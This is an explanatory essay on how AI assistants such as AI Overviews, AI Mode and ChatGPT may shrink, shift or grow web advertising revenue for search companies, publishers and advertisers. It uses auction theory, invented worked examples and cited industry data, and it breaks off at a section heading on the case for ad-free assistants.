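# AI assistants and the future of web advertising

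## How advertising pays for the web, and what an assistant changes

Most of what people read on the web is free because advertisers pay for it. Search engines sell advertisements beside their results. Publishers, the websites that produce content and earn money from visitors, sell space on their own pages, and many of their visitors arrive from search engines. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use language models to answer questions in conversation, so a user may get an answer without opening a search engine or a publisher's site. Some observers expect this to reduce advertising revenue. Others expect advertising to move into the conversations and earn more there, and a smaller group argues for assistants that carry no advertising.

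### Two streams of money

The *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), published annually by the US online advertising trade body IAB and the accounting firm PwC, put US internet advertising revenue at $294.6 billion in 2025. Search brought in $114.2 billion (38.8%) and display $81.6 billion (27.7%), with video making up most of the rest.

In search advertising, a company pays for a link that appears when somebody searches for a particular word or phrase. It normally pays only when the user clicks, an amount called the cost per click, or CPC. Clicks on these links are called sponsored clicks, and clicks on unpaid results are called organic clicks. Display advertising covers the banners, animations and sponsored items that surround an article. Advertisers usually pay for it by the impression, which is one showing of one advertisement, at a price set per thousand impressions. This price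 is called the CPM (the M stands for *mille*, Latin for thousand).

Google earns money from advertising on its own search pages and from advertising it places on partners' websites and apps, and it pays those partners for the space. The glossary in *FAQs and General Information*, from Google's parent company Alphabet, calls the partner advertising "Google Network" and puts the search advertising under "Google Search & other", which it mostly makes up. In the second quarter of 2026, Google Search & other brought in $63.3 billion and Google Network $7.3 billion, according to the trade news site PPC Land (2026).

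Publishers' advertising revenue from searchers is the number of visitors times the number of advertisements each one sees times the price per impression. In an invented example, 1,000 searches send 400 people to publishers' websites, each visitor sees three advertisements, and the CPM (price per thousand impressions) is $5. The publishers earn $6 from 1,200 impressions. If only 300 people visit, they earn $4.50.

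### What a thousand searches earn

The search company's income has more moving parts:

**search revenue = queries × share of queries with advertisements × sponsored clicks per such query × cost per click**

This example also uses invented figures. Of 1,000 result pages, one for each query, 25% have advertisements, which is 250 pages. Users make an average of 0.2 sponsored clicks on each of those pages, or 50 clicks in total. At an average of $2 per click, the revenue is $100. Advertising revenue per query, which the trade calls the monetization rate, is therefore 10 cents.

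| Change (all figures invented) | Calculation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 × 25% × 0.20 × $2.00 | $100 |
| 10% more queries | 1,100 × 25% × 0.20 × $2.00 | $110 |
| Fewer queries with advertisements | 1,000 × 20% × 0.20 × $2.00 | $80 |
| Fewer sponsored clicks per such query | 1,000 × 25% × 0.15 × $2.00 | $75 |
| Dearer clicks | 1,000 × 25% × 0.20 × $2.50 | $125 |
| More queries, fewer clicks on each, slightly dearer clicks | 1,200 × 25% × 0.15 × $2.20 | $99 |

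Because the factors multiply, offsetting a fall in one requires a proportionately larger rise elsewhere. For example, a 25% fall in clicks requires a 33% rise in price. In the last row, which matters most for arguments about AI search, users click a quarter less often on each page with advertisements, yet the company earns almost exactly what it did before. Lower click rates alone therefore do not show that revenue has fallen.

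For search, Alphabet publishes the yearly change in paid clicks and in CPC, but the number of paid clicks combines the first three factors. It also includes clicks on advertisements in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, according to the company definition quoted in Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 8% and CPC rose 4%. Multiplied together, these increases give the 12% growth in search revenue reported in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Nobody outside Google can tell from those two numbers whether the extra clicks came from more queries, advertisements on more pages, or more clicks on each page.

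### How an auction sets the price of a click

Google sets the cost per click (CPC) through a new auction for every search. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) traces the history of this auction format. From 1994, websites sold most advertising by the thousand impressions, through individually negotiated contracts that typically started at a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, later called Overture, let advertisers bid for clicks on keywords of their choice and charged each advertiser the amount it had bid.

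That design was unstable. If a page had two places and three advertisers who valued a click at $10, $4 and $2, the second advertiser would bid $2.01 to be sure of a place. The first would bid $2.02 to stay on top, the second would then bid $2.03, and so on, which gave an advantage to whoever had the fastest bidding software. In February 2002 Google introduced a rule under which each advertiser pays only what it needs to keep its place, even if it bid more. Under that rule the three can bid what a click is worth to them, and the top two pay $4 and $2.

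Edelman and colleagues point out that payment by the click is a compromise between advertisers, who would rather pay only for completed sales, and search engines, which would rather be paid for every search.

*Online Ad Auctions* (Varian, 2009) sets out the standard rules for search advertising auctions. The search engine estimates each advertiser's expected click rate, which is the share of users likely to click its ad. It multiplies this rate by the advertiser's bid to get a score, and ranks the advertisers by score. For each click, an advertiser pays the score of the advertiser ranked just below it, divided by its own expected click rate.

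Suppose advertiser A bids $5 and the search engine expects 2% of users to click, which gives a score of 0.10. Advertiser B bids $3 but has an expected click rate of 5%, for a score of 0.15, so B takes the top place. To keep it, B must match A's score of 0.10, so it pays 0.10 ÷ 0.05 = $2 per click.

The lower bidder, B, wins because the search engine gets paid only when someone clicks. B brings in 5% × $2, or 10 cents, each time its advertisement appears in the top place. In 2006, Yahoo still ranked advertisers by bid alone and charged each the next bid down. Under that system, A would win, pay $3 a click and bring in 6 cents each time its advertisement appeared.

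The auction Google runs is more complicated. Google (2008) publicly described much the same steps, but with a broader "quality score" in place of the click rate alone. Google's *About Ad Rank* now lists six factors, including the quality of the page the advertisement links to, the user's location and device, and minimum scores that an advertisement must reach to appear. Google also runs separate auctions for the space above the results and for other parts of the page.

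The minimum scores give Google more control than it would have in a textbook auction. In an example from Google, five advertisers with scores of 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5 compete for up to four places above the results, where the minimum is 40. Only the first two qualify. The advertiser with 50 has no eligible rival below it, so it pays just enough to meet the minimum. By changing the minimum, Google can affect both how many advertisements appear and what some of the winners pay.

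If an AI-written answer at the top of the page makes everyone half as likely to click an advertisement, A's expected click rate drops to 1% and B's to 2.5%. B still wins and its price is still $2 ($5 × 1% ÷ 2.5%), but each showing earns 5 cents instead of 10. In this simple auction, a general loss of clicks doesn't change CPC, so a steady CPC is poor evidence that AI answers do no harm. CPC changes when advertisers change their bids, and they would have good reason to bid more if the people who still click are more likely to buy.

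### AI Overviews, AI Mode and standalone assistants

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. An AI Overview is a summary that a version of Google's Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages, with links to them. It usually appears above the ordinary results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) tested 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and found that 13.7% of them produced an AI Overview. The rate was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Half the sample was about sport, so the rate across everyday searches could be quite different.

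Such a page still has the list of links and places for advertisements. The factor most obviously at risk is sponsored clicks per query, since a reader who already has the answer has less reason to click on anything. The number of queries could rise, though, if people start asking Google things they would not have bothered to type before.

AI Mode, which Google began testing in March 2025 and opened to all US users that May, is a bigger departure. It replaces the page of links with an answer and invites follow-up questions. This removes the old places for advertisements, so the share of queries with advertisements depends on where Google chooses to put them.

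AI Mode also makes query counts harder to compare with those from ordinary search. Suppose a shopper used to type one query and click one advertisement, worth 10 cents to Google on average. If the same shopper now asks AI Mode four questions before clicking the same advertisement, Google still earns 10 cents, but its revenue per query falls to 2.5 cents. Comparisons between a page of links and a conversation should therefore be made per task, but Google publishes no such figure. The two products are also getting harder to separate. Google's chief executive described AI Overviews and AI Mode as "one seamless search experience" in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026).

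Standalone assistants reduce the first factor, the number of queries. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and when someone asks it a question they would once have asked Google, Google loses the query and any revenue it might have earned. The same identity applies to the assistant's owner, but with different values, some of them zero. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the main services as of May 2026. ChatGPT had begun to show labelled ads below its answers to users on its free and low-priced plans. OpenAI sells these ads by auction at a CPM or a CPC. Microsoft's Copilot also showed ads below its answers. Perplexity let users buy products in the conversation but took no payment for listing them, and Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of advertising.

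| Product | Factors it could change for Google |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews | Sponsored clicks per query (down); queries (up); CPC (either way) |
| AI Mode | Share of queries with advertisements; sponsored clicks per query; the meaning of "a query" |
| Standalone assistants | Queries (down, if users switch; no change if they ask new things) |

### Whose income?

AI can reduce publishers' advertising revenue without reducing Google's, but discussions of AI "eroding" web advertising tend not to distinguish between the search company, the publisher and the advertiser. In the invented example of a thousand searches, 400 people would have visited a publisher. If an AI answer satisfies 100 of them, publishers lose $1.50, while Google loses nothing as long as sponsored clicks don't fall.

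Xu and colleagues looked for that split in their data. At least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited carried display advertising, so many of those publishers lose money when readers don't visit. Subscription sites lose too, since people who don't visit are unlikely to subscribe. Google's sponsored links still appeared on some of the result pages with AI Overviews, so the researchers conclude that AI Overviews preserve Google's advertising income while displacing that of publishers.

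Their data support only part of that conclusion. The team counted advertisements but didn't measure clicks, and under CPC pricing Google earns nothing from an advertisement that nobody clicks. Sponsored links also appeared on only 164 of the 7,583 pages with an AI Overview in the sample, because few companies bid on trending news and sports queries. Google therefore had little advertising income to lose on these searches. It makes its money mainly on searches by people about to buy something, and the sample contains very few of those.

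National totals can hide the same split. US internet advertising revenue grew 13.9% in 2025, but IAB and PwC found that the ten largest companies took 84.1% of it, up from 80.8% a year earlier. IAB and PwC list AI interfaces among several pressures on publishers' revenue. The display total does not show what publishers earn either, since much of its recent growth comes from retailers selling advertisements on their own shopping sites.

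Advertisers buy clicks to get conversions, which are the actions they want visitors to take, such as making a purchase. In the invented example, they paid $100 for 50 clicks. If 4% of those clicks lead to a sale, they get two sales at an advertising cost of $50 each. Suppose AI answers cut the clicks to 40 and the price rises to $2.50 per click, but the remaining visitors are more serious and 5% of them buy. The advertisers still spend $100 and make two sales, and the search company's revenue is unchanged. If the conversion rate stays at 4%, however, each sale costs $62.50, and the advertisers bear the loss.

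Advertisers may have some room to absorb higher prices. Varian, who worked at Google as well as at Berkeley, estimated from a private sample of auctions that clicks were worth between 2 and 2.3 times what advertisers paid for them. The estimate dates from 2009 and is an average, so many advertisers will have had thinner margins. He also found that advertisers kept less of the value when every ad slot on the page was sold, because they had to compete harder for a slot. An assistant with room for only one or two ads under each answer could well have the same effect, raising the price its owner receives per click and reducing advertisers' surplus.

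## The case that answers will shrink advertising

Some analysts expect AI answers to remove sponsored clicks faster than advertisers raise their bids for the clicks that remain. The strong version of this view is that total advertising spending will fall, and the weak version is that advertisers will spend the money elsewhere and publishers will lose it.

### Who makes the argument

Boone, an analyst at the investment bank Citizens, downgraded Alphabet in October 2026. According to 中金在线's *大行评级｜Citizens：降Alphabet评级至“与大市同步”，搜索业务面临逆风* (2026), his main reason was that knowledge workers increasingly use AI chatbots for searches that used to earn advertising revenue. That might explain why Google's queries were growing faster while its earnings from them lagged. Silverio (2026), in *How Is AI Really Impacting Google?*, similarly concludes that AI has made search a bigger market, but that Google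 has a smaller share of it and finds it harder to earn money from each search. Forrester (2026), in *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow*, argues that AI Mode is growing faster than its revenue.

Others worry mainly about publishers. The economists Agarwal and Sen warn that AI answers can replace the visits that fund the material they draw on. Their field experiment supports only the narrower claim that publishers lose visits, since AI Overviews reduced organic clicks but not sponsored ones. Reddit, which sells advertising beside its users' discussions, said in October 2026 that its traffic from search had fallen meaningfully. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, plans to push more visitors to log in, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026).

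These arguments concern Google or publishers, not advertising as a whole, so the strong claim needs some further reasoning.

Analysts had already warned investors of this in June 2023, when they downgraded Alphabet twice over the threat from AI to search advertising. Fortune (2023) reported that Bank of America disagreed and thought the use of language models could lead to more searching. Results through 2025 supported Bank of America's view. Growth in Google's search revenue rose from 10% in the first quarter to 17% in the fourth, according to Search Engine Journal. It reached 19% in early 2026, then slowed to 12% in the third quarter, which Google attributed partly to AI Mode's lower earnings.

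### How an answer removes advertising

Сизов (2026) points out in *Здобутки штучного інтелекту Google справили песимістичне враження на експертів* that a chatbot that works well gives a clear answer, so the user has no need to click on a link or an advertisement. How much this costs Google depends on whether shoppers do the same. The marketing agency Fractl surveyed 1,004 US consumers in 2026, and 25% said they had replaced Google with AI for product and shopping research, not far below the figures for how-to guides (32%) and health information (29%). Yet only 13% started their purchase research with a chatbot, while 47% started with a search engine.

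Conversations also have less room for advertisements. A page of results can carry several sponsored links above and below the unpaid ones, while a written answer takes up much of that space, especially on a phone. Google has tried to put more advertising into AI Mode, but Сизов reports that it carries fewer advertisements and brings in less revenue than the main search page. This gap may be temporary. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google extended AI Mode advertising to ten more countries in the same week that investors sold Alphabet's shares over the issue. Each turn in a conversation is also another chance to show an advertisement.

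Assistants may also shrink advertising by replacing a list of rivals with one recommendation. Suppose someone comparing car insurance clicks on ads from three insurers, each of which pays the search company $5 for the click. The search company earns $15, although only one insurer gets the customer. If an assistant recommends a single insurer and the shopper clicks only there, that click would have to cost $15 to bring in the same revenue. An insurer might well pay that much, since a click from a shopper who has already decided could be three times as likely to end in a sale. But if the assistant recommends an insurer without charging it, the insurer gets the customer for free and has much less reason to advertise.

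Fractl has some evidence that people now use search engines less to compare products this way. It tracked search terms over the year to April 2026 and found that 36% of comparison queries, such as "Toyota Camry vs Honda Accord", were losing volume, as were 34% of queries by people ready to buy and only 19% of informational ones. Fractl had expected informational queries to decline most. But it measured only search volumes, so it can't show that the missing comparisons went to chatbots. It also points out that people who get a recommendation from an assistant often search for the brand by name afterwards, which gives the search engine another chance to sell a click.

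Users may also object to advertising in something they treat as an adviser. People put up with a crowded results page because they can scroll past the sponsored links. But when somebody asks an assistant which mattress to buy, an advertisement next to the answer gives them reason to wonder who paid for the advice. If switching to an assistant with fewer advertisements is easy, competition would keep the number down. This argument is plausible, but it rests on a guess about how users will behave. In Fractl's survey, 56% were already at least somewhat sceptical of AI product recommendations. That could mean that advertising would greatly damage trust, or that it would have little effect because trust is already low.

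Finally, there may be no human to see the advertisement. A shopping agent, an AI program that compares or buys products for a user, has no use for a banner, and advertisers won't knowingly pay to show one to a program. This is still mostly a concern for the future, since only 5% of Fractl's respondents said their purchases end inside an AI tool.

### Can higher prices make up for lost clicks?

If sponsored clicks fall by 20%, the CPC has to rise by 25% to keep revenue the same, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. In general, if clicks fall by a fraction *d*, the CPC has to rise by *d* ÷ (1 − *d*), which increases faster and faster as *d* grows.

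| Fall in sponsored clicks | Rise in CPC needed to hold revenue |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 60% | 150% |

Prices are most likely to rise this far when the fall in clicks comes from having fewer places to advertise. In the earlier auction example, three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. With two places on the page, the top advertiser pays $4 a click and the second pays $2. If the places get 60 and 40 clicks, revenue is $320, or $3.20 a click. If the second place is removed and half the people who would have clicked there click on the remaining advertisement instead, that advertisement gets 80 clicks at $4 each. The search company still earns $320, with 20% fewer clicks and a 25% higher average price.

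That result could easily change. If none of those 40 people click on the remaining advertisement, revenue falls to $240. Removing a place also cuts revenue, from $230 to $200, if the second advertiser values a click at only $2.50, because the winner then has only a weak rival to outbid. The search company could set a higher minimum price, but it would have to guess correctly what the winner can afford.

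Scarcity helps much less when the places remain and users stop clicking. Advertisers will then bid more only if the remaining clicks are worth more to them. Suppose 100 clicks used to produce four sales, and 20 of those clicks disappear:

- If the 20 people were never going to buy, the other 80 still produce four sales. Each click is worth 25% more, so bids can rise by 25% and revenue holds.
- If they were half as likely to buy as the average visitor, the other 80 produce 3.6 sales. Each click is worth 12.5% more, and revenue falls by 10%.
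- If they were typical visitors, a click is worth what it was before, and revenue falls by the full 20%.

When advertisers bid according to the value of a click, search revenue falls in proportion to the sales that advertising no longer brings in. Losing clicks from people about to choose a product therefore reduces revenue more than losing idle clicks, so a fall in searches comparing products would matter more than a fall in questions about headaches.

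Advertisers' margins limit how far higher prices can make up for fewer clicks. Varian estimated in 2009 that clicks were worth 2 to 2.3 times their price. On that estimate, the average advertiser could pay at most 100% to 130% more per click, which would offset a 50% to 57% fall in clicks. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found a larger fall on informational queries, where PPC Land reports that the click rate on advertisements dropped from 19.7% to 6.34% once AI Overviews appeared. The price per click would have to more than triple to make up for that. However, Seer's comparison was not an experiment, and Google earns most of its money on other kinds of query.

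Advertisers can also spend elsewhere. If a shoe company can find customers on Instagram or Amazon at the old price, it has little reason to pay Google 25% more. Google would then lose revenue, but total advertising spending would not fall.

For Google as a whole, the problem is still hypothetical. Its paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026, although Rijo notes that this was slower than the 11% growth over the first nine months.

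### Gartner's forecast and what happened

The best-known prediction of decline came from the research firm Gartner (2024), which forecast in February 2024 that traditional search engine volume would drop 25% by 2026. Its analyst Alan Antin called generative AI tools "substitute answer engines" that were taking over queries people would once have typed into a search engine. Search Engine Roundtable's *Only 20% Of SEOs Think Search Volume Won't Change By 2026* reported a poll in which almost 40% of search specialists expected a fall of 25% or more.

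Search Engine Journal objected at the time that AI answers cost too much to replace search, and that Gartner had assumed search engines would stay as they were. The cost objection looks weak now that AI Mode has about a billion monthly users. The other objection was a good one, because Google put AI answers into its own search engine and so kept many users who might otherwise have left.

The available evidence suggests that the predicted fall did not happen. Writing for Google in May 2026, Mohan (2026) said in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* that queries were at an all-time high, mainly because of the new AI features. Independent data from a panel of more than 20 million people, run by the data company Datos and described in Anicca's *The State of Search in 2025*, show that AI tools accounted for 0.77% of US desktop activity in December 2025 and that visits to traditional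 search engines had grown over the year. In January 2026, after surveying 377 US consumers, Gartner (2026) itself described AI tools as "far from replacing traditional channels".

Neither measure exactly matches the one Gartner forecast. The Datos figures leave out phones, and Gadget Hacks points out that Google does not say whether it counts follow-up questions in AI Mode as separate queries. Searches on the old page of links could have fallen while Google's total rose, but only Google would know whether they did.

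Fractl misreads its own data when it says that the forecast nevertheless came true, with a 29% decline by April 2026. It looked at about a million popular search terms, which together had 35.4 billion searches a month. Terms that had lost more than 15% of their volume in a year made up 10.29 billion of those searches, or 29%. This figure is the share of searches made on shrinking terms, and does not measure how much searching has shrunk overall.

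Fractl adds that growth in other terms outweighed the decline, for a net gain of 16.8 million searches. But that figure appears to be the total volume of the growing terms (10.31 billion) minus the total volume of the shrinking ones. That difference doesn't measure change over time, so the published totals don't show whether searching rose or fell.

Gartner's missed forecast is weaker evidence against the argument that answers will shrink advertising than it might seem, because it was about the number of queries, which is only one factor in search revenue. In 2026 Google had record queries but slowing revenue growth.

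### What would count against each claim

US internet advertising revenue grew 13.9% in 2025. This counts against the strong claim but doesn't refute it, because assistants still handled a small share of shopping and spending might have grown faster without them. Better evidence against the claim would be advertising that keeps pace with consumer spending even after assistants have taken over much of product research. It would also count against the claim if advertisers who lost search clicks moved all of that budget to social media, shopping sites or the assistants themselves. A fall in total advertising during a recession would prove little either way.

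The weak claim would be hard to defend if publishers' visits held up. Google's *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* describes total organic clicks to websites as "relatively stable" from one year to the next. But Google has not published click rates for AI Overviews or AI Mode, as Southern notes, and a stable total can hide large losses for some sites. PPC Land cites data from the analytics company Chartbeat in which publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views lost 60% of their search visits over two years. ChatGPT supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

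Independent figures showing steady search visits to publishers of all sizes would therefore be strong evidence against the weak claim, as would evidence that assistants send publishers enough readers to replace the ones they lost. Licence fees from AI companies could replace some of the lost advertising revenue, but Agarwal and Sen point out that the fees would not replace the subscribers and audience data that publishers get from visits. They also expect large publishers to negotiate better deals than small ones, so a few well-publicised agreements would not show that publishers in general had recovered their losses.

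## The case that advertising will move into assistants and grow

Advertisers who stop paying for clicks on a page of links could pay to appear in conversations with AI assistants instead. Google and OpenAI both expect this to happen, and expect these conversations to be worth more to advertisers than pages of links were. Both companies sell the advertising, so they have an interest in predicting this.

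### What people tell an assistant

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes people who come to ChatGPT with a goal, such as choosing software or planning a renovation, and explain what matters to them and what limits they face. That is far more than a search engine learns from a keyword. Somebody who tells an assistant that they have wide feet, run on trails and can spend $120 has described nearly exactly what they would buy, which a search for "running shoes" does not do.

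A commercial need may also emerge partway through a conversation. PYMNTS's *83% of ChatGPT Ad Triggers Don’t Exist in Traditional Search* gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a team's workflow problem and then discusses software options over eight exchanges. Few advertisers would bid on the opening question, but by the end the user is a well-informed buyer. The advertising system has to infer this from context because there is no keyword to match.

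Google makes a similar argument about searches that used to carry no ads. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), a JP Morgan analyst said Google had historically shown ads on about 20% of queries. Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, replied that he saw room for that share to rise, because Gemini models understand long and complex searches that were once hard to earn money from.

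How much revenue this would add depends on which searches gain advertisements. In the earlier invented example, 250 of 1,000 result pages carried advertisements and earned 40 cents each, or $100 in total. If Google adds advertisements to 50 more pages and they also earn 40 cents each, revenue rises by 20%. But those pages probably had no advertisements because few companies wanted to advertise on them. If they earn 10 cents each, revenue rises by only 5%.

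Shoppers who can discover, compare and buy products within an assistant have fewer chances to give up between websites, so more of them should end up buying. The cosmetics retailer Ulta Beauty already lets people compare products and pay for them inside AI Mode and the Gemini app. Google is also testing "Direct Offers", which let retailers show special offers in AI Mode to people who seem ready to buy.

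The research firm SemiAnalysis makes the most ambitious version of this case in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* (Doug, Patel and colleagues, 2025). Its example is a user who needs a lawyer after a drunk-driving arrest. A search engine spends about the same on that query as on any other. An assistant could spend $50 on computing to research local lawyers and contact several of them, because the new client is worth thousands of dollars to the lawyer who gets the case. That lawyer would then pay a fee for the referral.

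They thought display advertisements in ChatGPT were unlikely, but OpenAI began showing advertisements about six months later. Their argument also supports assistants making money more than it supports advertising growing. A business that pays the assistant a commission on every sale may well cut its advertising budget to pay for it, and they picture companies spending very little on advertisements.

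### Are longer questions worth more?

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that queries in AI Mode were three times as long as traditional searches, and that a significant portion led to a follow-up question. Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports that he gave the same ratio in October 2026. Schindler said in July, according to PPC Land, that more specific questions create opportunities for more relevant advertisements.

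Length alone is poor evidence of a prompt's value to advertisers. A law firm would pay well for a click from the three-word search "divorce lawyer Leeds". A request to explain the causes of the First World War to a ten-year-old, in under 200 words and without too many dates, is much longer and worth almost nothing to an advertiser. Many of the extra words in a conversation are instructions about the answer, from which an advertiser learns nothing about what the user might buy.

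The comparison also mixes different kinds of questions. If people take difficult questions to AI Mode and keep typing simple ones into the ordinary search box, AI Mode queries will be longer even if nobody has changed how they shop. And one long question may replace three short searches, each of which would have given Google a chance to sell a click.

Short searches remain important to advertisers even where Google adds an AI answer. In *Adthena*, Rijo (2026) reports data from the search advertising company of the same name showing that searches of one or two words now account for most views of ads alongside AI Overviews. The company's April data had shown the opposite pattern. The data cover ad views in AI Overviews, not revenue or AI Mode, but a pattern that reverses within months gives little support to a general rule about search length.

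Sales per click for long and short queries would be much better evidence. In April 2026 a Bernstein analyst asked whether AI tools were shortening the path to a purchase and producing more sales per visit. Schindler answered that search was in an "expansionary moment" and gave no figure.

### Who gains from better matching?

Suppose 100 people click on an advertisement from a shop that sells only wide running shoes. Twenty of them want wide shoes, and a tenth of those buy a pair. The shop earns $50 on each of these two sales before advertising costs, so the 100 clicks are worth $100, or $1 each.

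Now suppose an assistant knows who has wide feet and shows the advertisement only to those 20 people. The shop still makes two sales, so each click is worth five times as much, $5, but the total value of the advertising hasn't changed. That total grows only if the other 80 people see advertisements that suit them better. If they fall into four more groups of 20, and each group sees an advertisement for a specialist shop that does just as well, the 100 clicks produce ten sales worth $500.

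The assistant's owner may not get much of that gain. In the auctions described earlier, the winner pays only enough to beat the next advertiser. If several similar shops were competing for the original 100 clicks, the price would have been close to $1 and the owner would have earned about $100. In the new arrangement, each specialist values a click at $5, but its nearest rival may be a general shoe shop that values the click at $1. The price then stays at $1, and the owner still earns $100 even though sales have risen fivefold. The owner gets a large share of the extra value only if several specialists compete for the same customer or if it sets a high minimum price.

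Schindler cited Hilton as a success story for AI Max, a Google tool that helps advertisers reach people who search conversationally. He said Hilton's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa got a third more clicks for a fifth of the spending. Taken literally, those figures mean Hilton's cost per click fell 85%. That is good for Hilton, but Google benefits only if Hilton responds by buying many more clicks.

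Early results from ChatGPT don't support the prediction that ads in assistants will produce more valuable clicks. *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's* (von Hoffman, 2026) reports that a paid visit from ChatGPT generated 89 cents in revenue, compared with $2.45 for one from Google Search. To get the same return, an advertiser could therefore pay only about 36% as much for the ChatGPT visit. The gap may narrow as OpenAI improves its targeting, which is much newer than Google's.

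### The precedent of mobile search

Google has been through a change like this before, when people began to search on their phones. Phone clicks were cheap in the early 2010s, since buying things on a small screen was awkward and advertisers bid less for visitors who seldom bought. Google's average CPC fell year after year, partly for this reason and partly because it was growing in countries where advertising costs less. Its annual reports show that the number of clicks more than made up for the lower price:

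| Year | Change in paid clicks | Change in average CPC | Google's advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | – | – | $36.5 billion |
| 2012 | +34% | −12% | $43.7 billion |
| 2013 | +25% | −8% | $50.5 billion |
| 2014 | +20% | −5% | $59.1 billion |

Over the three years to 2014, Google's paid clicks doubled, the average price per click fell by about 23%, and advertising revenue rose by 62%. Investors who looked only at the price would have concluded that phones were ruining Google. AI Mode's lower earnings per query could mislead investors today in the same way.

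But phones lowered the price of a click while increasing the number of clicks. The worry is that AI answers reduce the number, in which case higher prices would have to make up for the lost clicks. So far, though, Google's paid clicks have kept rising.

Search on phones also kept the page of links, with advertisements at the top, and let people search where they previously couldn't, such as in a shop or at a bus stop. Many of those searches were new, whereas some of the growth in AI Mode queries may just come from people taking more steps to finish the same task.

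Google also had little competition on phones. It owned Android and paid Apple to make Google the default search engine on the iPhone, so it kept most searches when people moved from computers to phones. Google has no comparable control over ChatGPT, which has more than a billion weekly users and sells its own advertisements. Advertising could move into assistants and grow there while Google's share of it shrinks.

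Finally, an assistant's answers cost more to produce than search results. Doug and colleagues point out that one more query costs a traditional search engine almost nothing, while an assistant can use more computing to give a better answer. Google says it has cut the cost of its core AI responses by more than 30% since it upgraded them to Gemini 3. Even so, revenue could follow the mobile pattern while profit does not.

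Mobile search is also a selective precedent, because it turned out well for the company concerned. Newspapers also moved to a new medium, but they gained far less revenue from online advertising than they lost from print advertising.

### Is the money new?

Advertising in assistants can grow quickly without making the whole advertising market bigger if companies move the money from Google, Instagram or Amazon's shopping pages. The market grows only when advertisers raise their total budgets, perhaps because they have found customers they couldn't reach profitably before, or when businesses that never advertised start advertising.

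OpenAI's evidence doesn't separate these cases. OpenAI says that small and medium-sized businesses now account for a material share of its advertising, but not how many of them were already buying advertisements elsewhere. It also quotes a technology partner's report that more than 80% of the visits from ChatGPT advertisements came from new customers. A new customer may have switched from another shop, or might have found the advertised shop through Google anyway.

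The PYMNTS headline figure, that 83% of ChatGPT's advertising triggers don't exist in traditional search, has the same weakness. The user with the workflow problem never typed "project management software" into ChatGPT, but might have typed it into Google later. A new place to reach buyers is valuable to advertisers, but it doesn't necessarily bring them more buyers.

There is only a little direct evidence about where the budgets came from. Digiday's *‘Maybe ChatGPT is a different kind of a place’*, written three months after OpenAI began testing advertisements, reports that the company was asking advertisers for experimental budgets rather than search budgets. One agency executive said that OpenAI had told them to take the money from anything else "up the funnel", meaning advertising that makes people aware of a brand before they are ready to buy. This approach was practical because OpenAI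 had only just introduced tools to track what people did after a click, and would have done badly in a direct comparison with Google.

Digiday also spoke to David Dweck, president of the agency Go Fish Digital, whose clients were preparing to advertise on ChatGPT. They were taking the money from programmatic display, ad space that software buys automatically, much of it on publishers' websites. This is one agency's account, and its clients had not yet started spending. If it is typical, publishers could lose both readers and advertising budgets to assistants.

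ChatGPT's advertisements didn't start the decline in Google's advertising on partners' sites. Rijo reports that Google showed 14% fewer advertisements there in the third quarter of 2026, but revenue from that business was already falling in late 2025, before ChatGPT carried any advertisements.

Some early spending looks like experimentation. AI Ad Economy's *More than 1,400 Brands Have Tested ChatGPT Ads Since Launch* tracks individual advertisers using data from the research company Sensor Tower. The electronics retailer Best Buy accounted for 28.3% of ChatGPT's advertising impressions in the first week, under 2% by early April and none by mid-May. Home Depot averaged less than 1% until early May, then passed 4% by the end of the month. A company's share can shrink because other advertisers join, but it can't fall to zero that way, so Best Buy seems to have run a test and stopped. Home Depot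 seems to have found a reason to continue.

Data from the ad tracker BIScience fit OpenAI's account less well. In April 2026, 59% of the ChatGPT advertising it observed sought a direct response, such as a sale, and 41% sought brand awareness. Direct-response advertising usually competes with search for money. An ad's purpose doesn't show which budget paid for it, but OpenAI's reason for leaving search budgets alone is weakening. By August, most ChatGPT campaigns paid by the click or used automated bidding for a result such as a sale, which makes them easier to compare with Google's.

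*ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* (Southern, 2026) concludes that neither revenue figures nor surveys show how much money has left search. National totals won't show it soon either, because ChatGPT's advertising is still small by comparison. By August 2026 it had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion worldwide, equal to about a third of one percent of 2025 internet advertising revenue in the US alone.

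An individual advertiser could test whether its spending on ChatGPT adds to its total budget or replaces other advertising. A retailer could advertise on ChatGPT in half of its regions, chosen at random, and let its managers adjust their other budgets as usual. If spending on Google and Instagram fell in those regions, the ChatGPT money had come from those budgets. If that spending held steady and the extra sales covered the cost of the ChatGPT advertisements, the retailer would have good reason to keep a larger total budget.

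## The case for assistants without advertising

Some AI companies have turned down advertising money. They mainly argue that a company that depends on advertising will eventually give its users worse answers, whatever its intentions. This argument is much older than chatbots, and Google's founders were among those who made it.

### Brin and Page's warning

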